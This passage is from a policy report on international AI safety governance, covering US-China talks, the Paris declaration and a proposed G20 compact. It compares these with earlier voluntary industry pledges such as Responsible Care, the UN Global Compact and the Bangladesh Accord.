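The US and Chinese governments have still talked about AI, and Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. AI guardrails were on the agenda in Beijing in May, though The Next Web considered Trump's account of the meeting more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by Stanford University's DigiChina, thought China had a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyber-attacks and crisis communication.

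Limits on the technology itself are harder to agree on. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) explains that neither the US nor China can easily call for restraint in cyber operations while both are testing what frontier models can do in an attack. The US National Security Agency was already testing Mythos, and Anthropic had accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

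After the September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue in November. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the country led China by at least a year and said he was "not looking to open it up". A president who believes that has little reason to accept a shared limit, because American firms gain more from racing ahead than from mutual restraint.

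By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and officials were relying mostly on direct contact between senior people, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If the channel starts working, it could fill one gap in the Seoul commitments, which do not provide for governments to share test results. Beijing could use it to warn Washington about a dangerous result at Zhipu, or at a firm that never signed anything. Other countries, including Britain, would depend on one of the two to pass the warning on.

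At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) quotes Trump telling NBC that "we didn't get into the definition". China's foreign ministry described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

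Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). That agreement might matter a great deal in war, but it puts no duty on firms.

### The governments that want more

Other governments have asked for stronger rules. On 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also want governments to share incident reports and consider a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

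Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France got governments and firms to support a single text. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, including the line that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". Lee Jong Ho had made much the same argument at Seoul.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments behind the declaration: Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. It counts ten companies, whereas Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, which had all signed the earlier Seoul pledge. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, to warn others early and to be able to shut down a system that goes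 wrong. Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

At a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

### The Manchester Compact

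Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree his compact at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 is better suited than the Council of Europe to reaching the firms on the Seoul list. Its members include the United States, China, South Korea, Canada and France, where eighteen of the twenty signatories are based. The other two are in the UAE, which isn't a member.

Burnham has set out four aims, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents, and independent experts should assess how well they manage those risks. The public should benefit from the technology. AISI is to propose technical standards for other governments to discuss.

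Few people know what form the compact will take, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarises reporting by Politico. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Some people in the British government expect standards that AI companies would largely police themselves, followed by a formal global agreement. The United States, China or both would probably resist that agreement. A Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

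The short time available also makes a treaty unlikely. The Council of Europe took 33 months to go from an outline of its AI treaty to the first signatures. Burnham has about a year, and he told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. The first stage could therefore look much like the Seoul commitments.

### Options between a pledge and a treaty

Governments have options between a firm's promise and a full treaty. The table compares a treaty with some less demanding options, using the nearest existing example of each.

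| Option | Nearest example | China included? | UAE included? | Effect on a firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Council of Europe convention | No | No | Must obey its state's law, once the state has ratified and legislated |
| Non-binding accord between states | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | None directly |
| One text for states and firms | Paris declaration of November 2026 | No | No | Makes a promise |
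| Matching national laws | Framework duties in the EU, California and New York | Not yet | Not yet | Faces similar duties in each market |
| Mutual recognition of tests | None yet for frontier AI | Only talks about methods | None known | Takes one test that several governments accept |

Of the options listed, only a non-binding accord between states has already included both China and the UAE. Governments could have made one in 2024, though perhaps only one as weak as the Bletchley Declaration, since China did not sign the firmer ministerial statement at Seoul.

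Countries could adopt matching laws without negotiating a treaty. Beijing, for example, could add a framework duty to its own rules. This is the easiest way to cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only China can do it. It would also give American firms less assurance than a treaty, since Beijing could change its law without breaking an international commitment.

Mutual recognition works best between regulators that trust each other. If AISI tested whether a model would help users with pathogens, South Korea or the EU could accept the result instead of repeating the work. Brookings notes that the American testing body already convenes an international network of safety institutes. During the Paris talks in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment while accepting that countries might supervise models differently.

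Extending this to China would be difficult, because a thorough test of a model's hacking skills is also useful to anyone planning an attack. Before Shenzhen, however, Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. The UAE may be easier to bring in. It belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, and joined Britain and South Korea in signing its November declaration on protecting AI supply chains. That declaration covers theft, smuggling and attacks on infrastructure, so it would be a starting point at most.

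### Whether pledges delay a treaty or prepare one

Critics worry that pledges take the pressure off governments. Trump's conduct fits this worry best. A week after the 21 countries asked for mandatory testing, he signed a voluntary accord with six American companies, and in November he rejected global rules altogether. The summit pledges have also moved away from severe risks. Perrigo found that the new company commitments at New Delhi did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on the dangers.

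The pledges probably didn't cause any of this, though. Trump's stated reasons are that regulation would stifle the technology and that America is ahead of China, and he would presumably give the same reasons if no firm had signed a pledge. The Seoul pledge also didn't deter the British and American governments from signing a treaty. They signed the Council of Europe's convention less than four months after the summit, although neither has ratified it.

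Some evidence suggests that voluntary pledges help prepare for a treaty. Burnham's aims of openness and outside assessment resemble what firms had already promised. Governments and developers endorsed the same text in the Paris declaration, which they had not done at the Seoul summit. A treaty with a shared threshold could also fit under the clause on international agreements in the Seoul commitments.

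Calls for a treaty grew loudest in late 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and those incidents probably did more to prompt the calls than any pledge did. If a treaty takes as long as the Council of Europe's has, governments need to begin years before they want to use it. Between collecting the firms' signatures in 2024 and proposing its compact in 2026, Britain could have been negotiating a treaty with the governments that were still willing.

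## What cross-border company pledges achieved in other industries

Since the 1980s, chemical makers, clothing brands and internet platforms have accepted commitments that apply in many countries without a treaty. Some are old enough that researchers have measured their effects. The commitments range in strength from a code on which firms graded themselves to a contract that let trade unions take a brand to arbitration.

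### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered because most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

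The best-known studies of Responsible Care cover the American version, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created in October 1989 and made a condition of membership. It had ten principles and over 100 recommended practices, but each firm set its own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a firm could in theory comply by using less office paper. Firms assessed themselves once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the code. Competition law also limits how far an association of competitors can punish a member.

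American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave King and Lenox data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Firms that joined the scheme were dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but so few firms joined or left that this test had little statistical power. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxic emissions over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have done more to improve non-members' performance than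 members', by drawing attention to non-members.

They think the result was poor because membership made good and bad firms look alike. A company with a bad record could join, point to the code after an accident and carry on as before.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to deal with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict membership, then tested whether predicted membership affected pollution at the plant in question. If Dow faced pressure from regulators over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it might be more likely to join, but that pressure wouldn't clean up its plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some of their estimates, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than that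 of comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its own by 6 percent a year.

The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66. They also report a larger drop, 5.75 per 100 plants, in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code. It is odd for some types of accident to fall by more than all accidents together, so the exact sizes deserve caution, but both methods estimate that membership reduced accidents.

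The likely reason a code would reduce explosions but not emissions is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and, after Bhopal, damaged every other chemical company too. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one firm's accidents did less harm to the rest of the industry after Responsible Care began. Steady pollution harms the polluter much less. Some of the Seoul promises are like preventing explosions, since a firm is itself harmed if its model weights are stolen. The promise to stop developing a dangerous model is more like cutting emissions, because the firm bears the burden and other people get most of the benefit.

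From 2005, the American association required members to pass an audit by an outside firm. A 2013 version of one study reported that members had begun to pollute less than non-members. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covers 1,136 facilities and reports no significant effect on accidents either. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, these results give little reason to expect that audits alone would fix the Seoul commitments.

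The American Chemistry Council, a trade body, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) that its members' sulphur oxide emissions fell 45 percent since 2017. Their hazardous air pollutants rose 2 percent, while the number of facilities reporting such pollutants grew 14 percent. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of either change is due to the Responsible Care code.

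### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in July 2000. A company joins when its chief executive writes a letter supporting what are now ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The UN Global Compact's *Business application handbook* reports more than 20,000 participating businesses, which makes it by far the largest of these pledges.

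Each member of the UN Global Compact must publish a yearly progress report, which nobody verifies. A Compact note on integrity says that it "does not aspire to become a compliance based initiative". The Compact does enforce the reporting requirement. A company that has fallen behind and still sends nothing by 31 December loses its membership the next day, and the Compact publishes its name. Sustainable Brands reported that the Compact expelled 657 companies in 2014. An older copy of the Compact's *Delisted Participants* page lists 16,095 members removed for not reporting, including some charities and associations.

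Members that do report face few other penalties, and the best study of their conduct shows the effect. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) followed 2,950 large American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined the UN Global Compact. It used analysts' ratings, which score a company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses at its suppliers. Adding a strength usually costs a company much less than removing a concern.

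Firms that joined gained 1.45 standard deviations more on strengths, such as written policies, than firms that stayed out, but their concerns, meaning problems, also grew by 0.71 more. When Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five similar non-members, the gaps shrank to 0.96 and 0.49 but remained statistically significant. In one version of the analysis, members' concerns rose and their strengths did not improve.

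The sample is small, and all the firms are from one country. Analysts may also look harder at a company that has just presented itself as responsible, although Berliner and Prakash tested for that and the pattern held. A thesis, *United Nations Global Compact*, reports more favourable results. In its data, members scored better than non-members throughout, but non-members improved faster. Firms that joined during the period made modest gains, especially on human rights and labour. A thesis is weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed article, but both studies found that joining came with some improvement on paper.

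The Compact's officials remove firms that miss a reporting deadline, and the Seoul pledge has no such rule. Judging by the Compact's record, Britain would get more documents if it did the same with the Seoul list, but perhaps not much else.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing at least 1,132 garment workers. *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023), from the Bangladeshi research institute BIGD, reports that the authorities had closed the building as unsafe the day before, and that managers pressured workers to go back in to finish urgent orders.

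Pledges were already in place. WSR Network's *WSR Success Story* (2017) names Walmart, Primark and the owner of Zara among the companies whose clothes the building's factories had made, and says that nearly all such companies had standards for suppliers and paid auditors to check compliance. The network campaigns for binding agreements, so it has a reason to stress this. But Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) similarly concludes that workers in the industry still faced poor conditions and chronic violations of their rights after more than two decades of voluntary codes.

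Within weeks, two international union federations and a group of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands promised to make their suppliers accept independent inspections and carry out repairs, to help make the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from factories that refused. The Accord was a contract. If a union thought a brand was breaking it, a committee with equal numbers of union and company members heard the complaint first. Either side could then go to arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides, and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the decision. In 2016 the unions brought two cases against brands whose names stayed secret. Both settled, one for $2.3 million.

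The agreement on garment factory safety in Bangladesh needed no treaty between governments. More than 155 brands had signed it by 2014, when ISHN's *Bangladesh blowback hopes for improved garment factory safety* described inspectors working through 1,800 factories and posting their reports online, with photographs of cracked columns and locked fire exits. According to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*, 220 brands eventually signed.

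The results look good, but they are hard to credit to the contract alone. Most North American retailers refused to join it and instead set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without unions as parties. In a survey that LSE published, 96 percent of workers in factories under either programme said they felt safe, and 90 percent said they could refuse to enter a building that looked dangerous. The survey groups the two programmes together, so it can't show whether arbitration made the difference. Both programmes had inspectors and buyers who could take their orders elsewhere.

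Other changes in Bangladesh at the same time included a rise in the minimum wage and buyers' growing reluctance to let work go to smaller factories, according to Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*. They compare garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the collapse, which can capture the combined effect of the Accord and these other changes but not the Accord's share.

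The Accord covered fire and building safety, and most other problems persisted. Ten years later, BIGD still found low pay, restrictions on unions and sexual harassment. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the new safety standards slowed the growth of an industry that is the main way out of extreme poverty in Bangladesh. If that is right, the standards hurt some people who would otherwise have got factory jobs. The Accord does seem to have changed what firms did, which most researchers have not found for the Global Compact.

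### The Christchurch Call

The Christchurch Call is the most similar of the four to the Seoul commitments. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Two months later Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and President Macron launched the Call in Paris with 17 countries, the European Commission and eight companies and platforms, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

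Governments promised to enforce their own laws against terrorist content while respecting free expression. The companies promised to stop people uploading and spreading it, to reduce the risks of live broadcasting and to report openly on what they did. The text contains no penalties and does not require anyone outside the companies to check whether they kept their promises.

In the Christchurch Call, as at Seoul, two governments with little power over most of the firms collected promises from them. The biggest firms signed while their own government stayed out, as with Zhipu and Beijing. The United States declined to join in 2019, citing concerns about free speech, and joined in 2021 under a different president. Defenders of pledges can fairly cite this as a case where companies went first and their government followed, though the election probably explains more than the companies' example.

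There seems to be no study of the Call that compares members with non-members, so the evidence comes from individual attacks. When a gunman broadcast a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Amazon's streaming site Twitch said it cut him off within two minutes of the first violence. The Christchurch broadcast had lasted about 17 minutes. But copies of the Buffalo video spread to other sites, and one got more than three million views. It would also be hard to separate the Call's effect from that of better detection software, which platforms had by then, or of an EU regulation that since June 2022 has required them to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

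### Which features went with results

The table sets the four beside the Seoul commitments.

| Text | Who accepted it | Who checks | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (American version) | About 130 to 160 chemical firms in the 1990s | The firms themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, not used in the 1990s | Fewer accidents, no cut in pollution against non-members, no clear gain from audits |
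| UN Global Compact | More than 20,000 businesses | Nobody verifies the reports | Expulsion for not reporting | More policies, but also more serious problems among American members |
| Bangladesh Accord | 220 brands, with unions | Independent inspectors, who publish their reports | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | Safer factories, though other reforms came at the same time |
| Christchurch Call | Eight companies and platforms at first, with 17 countries | Nobody is required to | None | Faster removal in some attacks, no controlled study |
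| Seoul commitments | 20 AI firms | The firms, plus outsiders "as appropriate" | None | Twelve firms with published frameworks by December 2025 |

Outside checks are the most commonly suggested remedy, and their record is mixed. Berliner and Prakash review studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits. One found that American plants that adopted it complied better with clean air law, while another found no improvement at British sites. The audits under Responsible Care made no clear difference. An auditor who confirms that a firm has the right procedures may be checking something that was not the problem. The Accord's inspectors examined the factory building itself, and their findings affected the factory's orders.

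Expulsion is a weak penalty if membership is worth little. A small company that the Global Compact removes can keep trading as before, and most of its customers will never know. A Bangladeshi factory that lost the Accord's brands, however, could lose most of its business. The Accord's force probably came more from the brands' orders than from any threat of public shame, and the Alliance's retailers had that leverage too.

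Pledges work better when few firms are involved, at least if a regulator can step in. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where a small number of operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute has twice passed its own assessment to the government's nuclear regulator, which shut a plant down in one of those cases. The operators also hardly competed with one another, so they had little to gain from cutting corners. There are just as few AI developers, but they compete hard with one another.

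In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that members need forums where they can change the rules. The AI summits gave the Seoul signatories such a forum until the agenda moved away from severe risks. Of the other conditions on this list, the Seoul commitments meet little beyond small membership. Their text provides for no compulsory inspection, sanctions or buyer with leverage. Laws have since given firms that sell in Europe or operate in California a regulator, as the nuclear operators had.

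### A contract in place of a pledge

The Accord suggests contracts as an option for governments that find pledges too weak and treaties too slow. A contract binds the firms that sign it, wherever they are, and no parliament has to ratify it. If it sends disputes to arbitration, it can also be easier to enforce abroad than a national law. Courts rarely collect a foreign regulator's fine, but under the New York Convention of 1958 more than 170 states have agreed to enforce the decisions of foreign arbitration tribunals. These states include the home countries of all twenty Seoul signatories, including China. If Zhipu signed such a contract and lost a case, the winner could ask a Chinese court to enforce the award, though the court could refuse on grounds of public policy.

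A contract needs somebody on the other side with a reason to sue, and it is not obvious who that would be in AI. In Bangladesh the unions represented the people who would die if a building fell. A few candidates:

- **Other developers.** Each has an interest in its rivals keeping their word, which is the assurance Anthropic said it lacked. But an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break competition law unless governments gave it an exemption.
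- **Large customers.** Banks, hospitals or ministries could write a developer's own safety framework into the contract when they buy a model, and so turn a promise to the public into a promise to them.
- **Governments as testers.** AISI could ask for its early access to models in a contract with a fixed notice period. After Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without it, Britain would then have had a claim to pursue. Developers would want something in return, such as government business.

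The second and third options depend on trade, so they reach mostly the same firms as the EU's law. The Accord also cost some of the brands that signed it little, because the repairs were mostly to other people's factories. An AI firm would be accepting limits on its own product, and a promise to stop could cost it billions. It would therefore bargain hard over the wording, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

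Even so, a contract could cover the more ordinary promises. A tribunal could decide whether a firm published a model's test results on release day, or gave a tester access thirty days before release. It could have settled the dispute between Google and the British parliamentarians.

### Where the comparison is weak

A model's dangerous abilities are much harder to see than a cracked column, which anyone can recognise in an inspector's photograph. Finding them depends on the tester's skill, and retraining the model or giving it better tools can bring out new ones. So an Accord for AI would need better inspectors than now exist outside the leading companies and a few government institutes.

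Three of the four texts also followed a disaster. The chemical firms were responding to Bhopal, the brands to Rana Plaza and the platforms to a video that millions of people were trying to share. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were serious and led to new promises about hacking, but nobody has yet used a frontier model to cause the mass deaths that ministers discussed at Seoul. A binding contract may become possible only after such a disaster, which would be a reason to draft one now so that it is ready.

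Most of the measurements also come from American firms. The studies of Responsible Care and Berliner and Prakash's study of the Global Compact show what voluntary pledges did in a country with strict environmental law and an active press. They show little about whether the pledges changed firms in the other countries they reached, which is what defenders of the Seoul pledge claim it does.

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had signed the pledge. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI has no comparable record yet. The incident reports that California now requires could become one if officials collect them from signatories and non-signatories alike and let researchers see them.
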